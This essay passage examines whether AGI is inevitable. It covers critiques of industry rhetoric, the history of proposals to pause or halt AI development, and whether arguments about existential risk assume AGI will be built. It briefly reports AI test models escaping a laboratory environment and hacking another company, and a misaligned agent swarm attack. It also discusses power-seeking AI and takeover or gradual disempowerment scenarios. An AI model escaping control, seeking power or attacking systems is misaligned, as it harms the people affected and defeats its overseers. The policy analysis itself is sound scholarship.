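AI Now has better evidence in a survey from early 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey bears directly on the companies' forecasts, but it concerns only one route to AGI and does not depend on the analysis of rhetoric. AI Now also dismissed FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test with closed questions. The best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of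 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AI Now may still be right that such tests are poor evidence of whether AI can cure cancer, but knowing who benefits from talk about AGI would not have helped anyone predict that score.

A speaker's interests matter when the speaker's word is most of the evidence. Fisher and Severini give the example of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, so the sample probably included too many people who already took AGI seriously. This is a reason to give the estimate less weight, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

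Barkett accepts that Altman and Amodei's essays may be right about what AGI will mean, but objects that their visions are no substitute for wider public deliberation. Fisher and Severini want more people to realise how hard the transformationalists' forecasts are to justify, partly because rivals who think AGI is inevitable will race to build it. Like Barkett, they say that discrediting the forecasters is not their main aim.

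A harder problem for Barkett is that almost anything an executive writes could confirm the theory. When Amodei discusses risks, Barkett reads this as absorbing them into an optimistic story, but if Amodei had left them out, critics would have accused him of hiding them. Amodei barely mentions Anthropic, and Barkett counts the omission as a subtle way of making the company seem indispensable. Barkett anticipates part of this objection and offers a sensible test, which is that a real concession should narrow the claims that follow it. Amodei arguably passes this test in places. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments and the need for data. Barkett grants that the list is a genuine attempt to set bounds but judges that it mainly serves to make the optimism look calculated. Another careful reader could disagree with that judgment.

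Barkett acknowledges not knowing whether the essays persuaded anyone. He describes them as attempts to establish an imaginary, because showing that the vision is collectively held would require evidence about audiences.

Barkett's practical proposals include public forums that would identify the points at which AI development could go in different directions and treat them as choices. AI companies would have to appear there as businesses with their own interests, on equal terms with everyone else. These proposals don't depend on the forecasts being wrong. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would have less time to set up such forums than one that thought AGI was a fantasy, but more reason to do so.

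## How part of the AI safety community came to argue for restraint

MIRI now asks governments to halt work on superintelligence, but its founders set it up in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence. For most of the time since, people who feared AI concentrated on alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend, and few tried to stop anyone from building AI. They had heard of the idea of stopping, because a well-known engineer proposed it in a magazine cover story in 2000.

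### Joy and relinquishment

In his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), the engineer Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that their products might copy themselves and that knowledge alone might be enough to use them for mass destruction. He considered moving into space, but thought it would leave most people behind. He also thought defensive shields could be as dangerous as the threat, since a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

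Joy's precedent was the US decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the government saw that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would end up arming America's enemies. A similar worry applies to AI models, which are expensive to train but easy for a thief to copy.

Joy rejected inevitability. He thought the world was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but that it still had time to change course and wasn't yet trying. He was less confident about enforcement, because ideas can be copied freely, whereas uranium has to be mined and refined. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access to commercial secrets on an unprecedented scale. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

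According to Singularity Weblog, there was a huge outcry, and critics called Joy a Luddite. The transhumanist philosopher Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on future technologies.

### Grace on the near-taboo

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace wrote that many people who thought AI might kill everyone still wouldn't discuss slowing it down. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research group known for surveying AI researchers, had spent months collecting the reasons people gave her. She agreed with a blogger called lc that the subject had been under a "quasi-taboo".

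Some of the reasons for not arguing for a slowdown were strategic. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that safety advocates would mostly slow down the friendliest American companies and let others get ahead. He also worried about betraying AI researchers who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill it needed. Other reasons were more personal. People who loved technology hated to side with Luddites, and some hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. People also associated "slowing down AI" with sabotage or terrorism, though it could mean lobbying companies to agree on when they would hold back a model.

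Grace's main complaint was that the community would attempt very ambitious technical work but dismissed ambitious coordination as unrealistic. In her mock history, its members set out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for 15 years, and give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional. Grace thought that if Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up then.

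The double standard is partly excusable because a dozen researchers can start work on alignment without anybody's permission, whereas slowing AI requires other people to change what they do. But alignment research helps only if whoever builds AGI uses it, so its supporters eventually had to persuade AI companies too.

Grace also noticed that people tended to treat every force as either zero or infinite. They talked as if being unable to stop AI forever meant being unable to delay it at all, and they called a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She thought that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces they face are weaker than commonly believed. As evidence, she listed valuable technologies that caution had slowed, including geoengineering and human cloning.

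She still conceded that "you probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever", so her essay is compatible with the strong inevitability claim. She wanted more time, because eight billion people could use an extra year to improve the situation, and relations between governments can change a lot in a year. The public can also change its mind quickly, as it did about covid in February 2020, so one year of delay might lead to more.

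### Coordination without world government

Many of Grace's friends pictured coordination as a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. She pointed out that people often act alike without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful rarely wear them in the street, because it would look odd. Governments with similar interests can also pass similar laws without negotiating.

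Grace argued that if AI is bad even for the person who builds it, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it, just as knowing that sand is bad to eat stops people from eating it. But people disagree about whether AI is bad, and one confident company is enough to build AGI and put others at risk, whereas a person who eats sand harms nobody else. Stigma could still have a large effect, because a company that needs thousands of engineers and a huge data centre can't easily ignore what people think of it.

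Her other argument concerned races. In her simplest game, two sides each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, so building always pays. Grace then added a 50% chance that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. On average, you would then get:

| Your choice | Your rival holds back | Your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
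| Build | −1 | −6 |

In this version, your best move is to do whatever your rival does. Both sides can hold back indefinitely as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

The result depends on the chance of disaster. In Grace's game, you should build regardless of what your rival does if that chance is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. She made up the stakes, and set extinction as no worse than losing your wealth to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, starting a race makes sense only when the chance of disaster is below about 8%. Grace put the median AI researcher's estimate at 5–10%, so many researchers' estimates would be close to that threshold.

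But the 90% threshold doesn't change, because once your rival builds, you face the danger whether or not you build too. So in this game, the horror of extinction is a powerful reason not to start a race, but it doesn't strengthen the case for staying out of one that a rival has already started. This makes it a better argument for inspections and treaties, which can assure each side that the other is holding back, than for one careful company stopping by itself.

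Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, your rival puts no effort into safety but benefits from half of your safety work. Your best choice is to put all your effort into safety, even though this cuts your chance of getting to AGI first from 50% to zero, because the rival, now certain to win, will be halfway to full safety. Grace admitted that the models were flawed and claimed only that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower.

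### From six months to a prohibition

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced that Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had signed it.

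The letter rejected the idea that nobody could stop, arguing that society had paused other technologies and "can do so here". But it asked only for a temporary pause, and explicitly not for one on AI development in general. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs, enforced by military action if necessary. In 2022 he had written that restraint by every powerful actor would only postpone disaster unless hardware and software progress halted worldwide. He mentioned that halt only in passing as an exception, but by 2023 he was asking for something close to it.

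That spring a Dutch software entrepreneur, Joep Meindertsma, founded PauseAI, which organized street protests to demand a pause. The group wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Like the letter, it treats a pause as achievable and doesn't ask developers to give up such systems permanently.

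In November 2023 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a way to enforce longer-lasting restraint. The later version, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), called for worldwide caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast it runs. Aguirre wanted to keep AI near the level of GPT-4, which took roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

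Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop at the limit, then require them to register any training run above a hundredth of it. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing. Once the US, China and the other countries that make advanced chips had signed an agreement, a United Nations agency would monitor the clusters directly and could refuse permission. This partly answers Joy's worry about enforcement. Aguirre compares large-scale computing to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and he notes that only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

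He acknowledged that the caps would become less effective over time. The computation needed to reach a given performance at recognising images had been falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If language models improve equally fast, then after five years a developer under a fixed cap could achieve what would originally have taken nearly a hundred times as much computation. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, which would gradually bring more ordinary computers under its control. Companies have also trained dozens of models above 10^25 operations since he wrote, so the same cap would now restrict what they already do.

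Aguirre called the loss of human control an "almost inevitable destination of unrestricted AI development", but he also wrote that building superhuman AI is "in no way inevitable". The statements are consistent because the first applies only if development is unrestricted. He wanted humanity to refrain from building superhuman AI for now and "perhaps" forever, with the option of going further once it had strong safety guarantees.

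MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it was known for. It thought alignment research was moving far too slowly, and it aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that international monitoring might have to begin with anyone who owned more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They thought governments could still prevent disaster. They wanted a halt with no fixed end, but would accept superintelligence if people someday learned to build it safely.

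In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence (dated 22 September on its website), which has gathered about 134,000 signatures. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably. This goes much further than the 2023 letter because the prohibition has no end date and would be permanent if either condition were never met. But it covers only superintelligence, so someone who thinks AGI is inevitable could sign it.

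### "Pacing" in 2026

By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

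Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Gold's title overstates what the employees asked for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not say that one should begin. He thought this made the letter easier to sign, as did the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown".

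Not all the signers wanted to slow AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The letter takes no position on whether anyone could prevent AGI, but it assumes that governments and companies could control the pace together, which is more than many people in the industry used to admit.

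Two months later Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
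- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Devor reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that he favoured government-enforced pacing or a full pause, but Amodei wrote in the essay that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. He was blunter in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined legislation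 that would include speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

So Amodei thinks people can choose how fast AI arrives and how safe it is, but not whether to do without it. In 2022 Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough to get a decent slowdown. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had expressed support for Amodei's proposal, though the American and Chinese governments had rebuffed it.

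The executives' support was also weaker than it sounded. Devor reported that Altman told staff he worried competitors wouldn't want to coordinate. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that companies could choose to hold back the release of new capabilities, but that research was unlikely to slow. Holding back releases would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not delay the development of AGI inside a laboratory.

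### The case against a pause, from people who share the fear

Many people who take the risk from AI seriously still oppose a pause, most often because they expect it to let someone less careful take the lead. Grace answers, in part, that advisers should also consider what the other side can do. If only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, then China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to accept. That works only if each side can check on the other, which Aguirre's chip controls are meant to allow.

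Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China so that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down without falling behind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This helps his second step but undermines his third, because China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

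A more technical objection is that hardware would keep improving during a pause, allowing a sudden jump in model size afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest affordable training run doubles in size every year. If a three-year pause stops the runs while chipmakers carry on as before, the first run after the pause can be eight times as large as the last one before it, and researchers never get to study the models in between. Regulators could avoid most of the jump by raising a cap on training runs in small steps, or by limiting chips as well. A pause might also reduce demand for chips. But researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, which inspectors can't count. Grace knew of no decisive analysis and thought the question could go either way.

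A related objection is that if AI development can be delayed only for a limited time, the delay should come when the most dangerous systems are close, because safety research will be most useful then. This is roughly why Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, and compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

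Amodei is probably right that today's models teach researchers more than those of 2023 did. But the 2023 letter also proposed using a pause to set up regulators and auditors and to track large pools of computing power, which didn't require better models. Three years later, he and more than a thousand others signed a letter complaining that the world still lacked tools to pace AI, and in September he regretted that laws take time to pass while AI advances quickly. A pause in 2023 might have been wasted, but governments could have used it to build some of what he now wants.

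Finally, some people think progress deserves a strong presumption in its favour. In 2004 More proposed a "proactionary principle", which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The case for progress is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Grace replies that people can favour technology in general and still reject particular technologies, such as radioactive toothpaste. She and Aguirre both expect narrower AI systems to deliver much of the medical benefit. If they are wrong, people will die who could have lived, and supporters of a long pause should count those deaths. A presumption in favour of progress is most convincing when people can correct their mistakes, and much less so for a machine that might permanently take control from them.

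### How inevitabilist the community had been

Grace thought many people around her saw technology as a path that the world must follow. She warned that she had only one person's view of a large community, and her own evidence suggests a mixture of beliefs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "we can't just 'decide not to build AGI'", because the chips were everywhere and the knowledge kept spreading. He made an exception for a complete worldwide halt, so he was making the conditional claim rather than the strong one, though with very little hope that the condition would be met. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a prediction about politics. He expected attempts to regulate AGI research to fail because voters and businesses like progress.

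Others weren't sure they wanted to stop AI development. In 2015 Nick Beckstead argued that getting advanced AI sooner could reduce humanity's total exposure to extreme risks, since AI might help deal with the other risks. So the community's long silence about stopping AI is weaker evidence of determinism than it seems, because only some people thought a halt was hopeless, while others thought it was undesirable or didn't want to fall out with their friends.

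Argument alone can't explain why part of the community came to favour restraint, because Joy had made much of the case in 2000. But argument does seem to have influenced the people who changed their minds first. Although Grace published her essay three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she had already been discussing the subject for months, and thought the people she argued with had moved towards her views. By then MIRI had also lost hope in its own alignment research, which made an unlikely treaty look better by comparison.

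Faster progress better explains why some people came to argue for restraint later. The pause letter came out days after GPT-4, and Amodei says that the events of 2026 changed his mind. Public opinion probably mattered mainly because it made restraint look achievable. In 2022 Grace found substantial but not overwhelming concern about AI in American surveys, and a year later Aguirre claimed that strong majorities opposed building machines smarter than people. But the public and the researchers were reacting to the same new models, so it is hard to say how much either influenced the other.

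Commercial interest may also have played a part. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to go public in June 2026, and Romero notes that some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing. The two companies were also ahead of their competitors, and a slowdown that applies to everyone tends to keep the leaders ahead. But that can't explain why more than a thousand employees signed, including some at companies that were behind. If most of them signed because recent events alarmed them, a few quiet years could change their minds, which would be a bigger problem for a permanent prohibition than for a delay of a year or two.

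## Whether arguments about existential risk assume that AGI will be built

The best-known arguments for existential risk assume much less than that AGI is inevitable, and the most pessimistic of them is usually made as part of a campaign that would be pointless if it were. Some critics still think that people who warn about extinction from AI have conceded the AI companies' main claim. They say that everyone debating how to survive AGI has accepted that it is coming, which leaves the public to choose only who builds it. This criticism is fair for some of the people who give these warnings.

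### The charge

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, gives the clearest statement of the objection that arguments about existential risk assume AGI will be built. AlgorithmWatch argues that people start with a speculative assumption that AGI will exist, then treat it as given, and then let it constrain every other policy. It thinks they should instead treat AGI as one possible outcome, which governments can promote or avoid. Otherwise, it says, people stop asking which AI systems they want and who should develop them, and ask only how to align superintelligence "given that it is coming".

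Timnit Gebru and three co-authors made a similar objection to the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), they denied that the AI race is "a preordained path" on which people can choose only their speed. They attributed the race to decisions driven by profit.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) makes the broadest version of the charge. In it, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from twentieth-century eugenics. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions). According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper, people use stories of both utopia and doom to justify building AGI. They present utopia as the reward and doom as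 the reason to trust only the right people with the work. Gebru and Torres add that the TESCREAL movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead of AGI, which implies that they think people can choose not to build it.

The funding history gives the charge some support. Globaia reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding came from people close to the seven ideologies. So some of the people who feared AGI also funded companies to build it, consistent with the argument for careful developers. But how they acted on their fear doesn't show that it rests on a belief that AGI is inevitable.

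AlgorithmWatch also objects that longtermists can turn even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations into a reason to neglect everybody alive today. This objection is in some tension with its first complaint. There are good objections to the longtermists' reasoning, but that reasoning can't depend on AGI being inevitable if it works just as well when the chance of disaster is 1%.

### A conditional claim, a forecast and a strategic premise

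The charge runs together three statements that people can accept or reject separately:

- **Conditional risk claim:** if somebody builds AGI in a certain way, catastrophe is likely.
- **Forecast:** somebody will build AGI by a certain date.
- **Strategic premise:** nobody can stop AGI, so the only useful work is making it safe.

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam at a particular site would probably collapse. This is a conditional risk claim, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone builds the dam. If she adds that she expects the dam to be built by 2035 because the government has approved the money, she is making a forecast. She adopts the strategic premise only if she says that protest is useless and everyone should concentrate on better concrete. Someone campaigning against the dam needs the conditional claim but has to reject the strategic premise.

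The strategic premise is close to the strong inevitability claim, combined with advice about what to do. A more modest version is that a particular group can't stop AGI. A dozen mathematicians might reasonably believe this about themselves and work on alignment because they are good at it. A government that can close data centres would find the same belief much harder to justify.

### Carlsmith's six premises

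*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while at Open Philanthropy, sets out one of the most careful arguments for existential risk. It concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. This is a lower bar than AGI, since an APS system needn't be good at everything.

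He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
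| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the numbers, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

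None of the six premises is simply that somebody will build APS systems. The first two are that people will be able to build them and will have strong reasons to. Premise 4 requires that somebody has deployed them, so it combines the decision to build with everything that might go wrong afterwards. If governments successfully banned APS systems, premises 1 to 3 could all be true, but premise 4 would be false. If, for illustration, Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 left no room for such a ban, and there is really a 30% chance of one, the overall probability would fall from 5.1% to 3.6%.

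Carlsmith did expect people to go ahead. He was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and wrote that "at least, some of us" are "going to barrel ahead anyway". This is a forecast about how people will behave, and he didn't present it as a law. He also wrote that humanity will probably become able to create agents more capable than itself "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". His argument doesn't use the strategic premise either, because he set aside what anyone could do to reduce the risk. He took up part of that question after joining Anthropic, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he speaks only for himself and treats restraint as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, alongside progress on safety and better evaluation of risk.

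The argument can easily become more determinist when other people restate it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that pairs Carlsmith's premises with its own. His premise that APS systems will become "possible and financially feasible" is paired with the claim that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future", which replaces a claim about feasibility with a forecast. The change hardly affects the question of whether such systems would be dangerous, but a legislator who reads only the second version will not see where legislation could make a difference.

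### *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains all three kinds of statement, but its central argument is conditional. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. He also argues that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Together these claims imply that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would be very dangerous if it were built. Their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone builds one.

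The forecast comes separately, from the surveys of experts whose sampling Fisher and Severini criticised. Bostrom comes closest to the strategic premise near the end of the book, where he compares humanity to a group of children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger. He thinks the chance that all of them will have the sense to put it down is almost negligible. That is a very pessimistic forecast, but it still depends on the children. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be odd advice from someone who thought nobody could influence the order of invention. (His technological completion conjecture doesn't contradict this, since it gives no dates.)

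Globaia notes that Bostrom nevertheless thought an aligned AGI should be built. This is a value judgment, and people can reject it while accepting everything he wrote about danger. His view supports Gebru and Torres' claim that some people who fear AGI also want it, though people can want AGI without thinking it inevitable.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. This claim is conditional, so someone could accept it and still think there is no chance that anyone will build superintelligence. The campaign for a halt that accompanies the book can succeed only if superintelligence is not inevitable.

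AlgorithmWatch gives Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article, which called for shutting AI down, as an example of determinism in a pessimistic tone. The label makes sense if it refers to technology's effects. Yudkowsky is close to certain about what superintelligence would do to humanity, which resembles the belief that technology drives social change. But he doesn't believe that technical change is autonomous, and that is the half of determinism that matters to whether AGI is inevitable.

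MIRI's governance website also hosts *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper about which events and changes in AI would make it harder for governments to restrain development if they ever wanted to. The question assumes that governments have some ability to restrain AI now and could lose it, so someone who accepted the strategic premise would have no reason to ask it.

The campaign does need to forecast that somebody may well build superintelligence fairly soon *if nobody prevents it*. This is a weak forecast, which even a convinced opponent of determinism can accept. If nobody could build superintelligence for another 300 years, the title might still be true, but governments could reasonably leave the treaty to their successors.

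### The arithmetic of risk

The relation between the conditional claim and the forecast is simple multiplication:

risk = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI this century and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. The table shows how different policies and assumptions change the risk. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | P(built) | P(catastrophe if built) | Risk |
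|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Restraint makes AGI less likely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Safety research halves the danger | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4% |
| AGI treated as certain | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| AGI treated as certain, but delay gives researchers more time | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |

An analyst who sets the probability that AGI will be built at 1 assumes that no treaty can lower it, and therefore that trying to prevent AGI is worthless. If the analyst then reports that safety research is more valuable than prevention, that result follows from the assumption and is not a discovery. This is the legitimate core of AlgorithmWatch's complaint.

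Even then, the last row shows that delay can be very valuable. People who hold the strong claim therefore have good reason to dismiss attempts to avoid AGI altogether, but not every kind of restraint.

The formula also explains a lot of the disagreement about restraint without any reference to determinism. In the starting case, reducing the chance of catastrophe if AGI is built by one percentage point cuts the risk by 0.8 points, while reducing the chance that AGI is built by one point cuts it by only 0.1. Someone with these estimates could sensibly spend a career on alignment while believing that governments could stop AGI tomorrow. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, a point off P(built) is worth 0.95 points, nearly ten times as much. MIRI's pessimism about alignment is therefore enough to explain why it values a halt so highly. (How much work it takes to gain a point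 either way is another matter, and nobody has good figures for that.)

The two factors also affect each other. A ban that stopped only the careful developers might cut P(built) to 0.6 but raise the chance of catastrophe given AGI to 0.15. The overall risk would then be 9%, slightly worse than doing nothing. This is a serious argument against partial restraint, and it doesn't depend on AGI being inevitable.

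### Timelines without policy conditions

Determinism does enter discussions of risk when people give a date for AGI without saying which policies they assume. Carlsmith cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, where in April 2021 the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. A reader can't tell from that date whether the forecasters expected governments to regulate AI heavily, lightly or not at all. AlgorithmWatch quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as writing that for business to go on as usual, current trends in AI "must effectively grind to a halt". This may well be true, but the wording makes a halt sound like an unlikely event that might happen to AI progress, when governments could also choose one.

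A few words are enough to avoid implying that AGI is inevitable. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen guesses that superintelligence is one to three decades away "absent strong action or disaster". He is as worried about the technology as most of the people AlgorithmWatch criticises, but his qualification shows readers that the date depends partly on what people do.

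Dario Amodei was less careful in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he wrote a few months before he called for AI companies to slow down. He writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and that it is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He doesn't mention there that his own company is among those handing over this power. His warning would be just as strong with "likely" in place of "inevitable", and it would leave readers more to decide.

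### Scenarios in which institutions only react

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds determinism in a newer kind of risk scenario, in which humanity loses control slowly. He concentrates on two examples from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption piling up until society collapses. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in each.

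Jedlička's main objection is that in these scenarios each change makes the next one worse and hardly anyone resists effectively. But people have resisted in the past. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time.

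Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If enough people expect AI to surpass humanity, they may react strongly enough to redirect its development or prevent the breakthrough they fear. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that comes before any technological one.

The objection is strongest against a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity. They write that it "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. That assumption is reasonable for studying how self-improvement might work, but a forecast that left out every law, strike and war would be a poor guide to what will happen.

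It is less clear that Kulveit and colleagues deserve the label. Kulveit criticised Mechanize for treating humanity's capacity to coordinate as fixed. His scenario considers revolt but assumes that AI-enhanced security forces would put it down. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and his co-authors discuss this only in passing. If the scenario is a warning about what happens when nobody acts, it leaves out effective resistance on purpose, but if it is a forecast, it needs a reason to think that resistance will fail.

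Jedlička gives no probabilities, so it is hard to know how far resistance should lower estimates of the risk. He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that social conflict over AI could end by strengthening the status quo, and that AI systems might try to take over regardless of public opinion.

Carlsmith's argument already includes much of the feedback Jedlička wants, although Jedlička lists it among the older accounts of sudden takeover. Carlsmith imagines smaller failures leading to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even global bans on certain systems. This is part of why he gives premises 4 and 5 probabilities well below 100%. Adding Jedlička's mechanisms would change those probabilities but not the argument's structure.

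### Research that plans only for a world with AGI

Finally, budgets may reflect determinism. AlgorithmWatch points to $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research focused on alignment, OpenAI's grants for work on the safety of "superhuman AI systems", and the UK government's Alignment Project, which has several international backers.

An individual alignment researcher doesn't have to think AGI is inevitable, because a 20% chance of it would be more than enough to justify the work. The problem arises when a whole field, or a funder with enough money to shape one, funds only research that is useful if AGI exists. It is then acting as if AGI were certain to be built, whatever the people in it believe.

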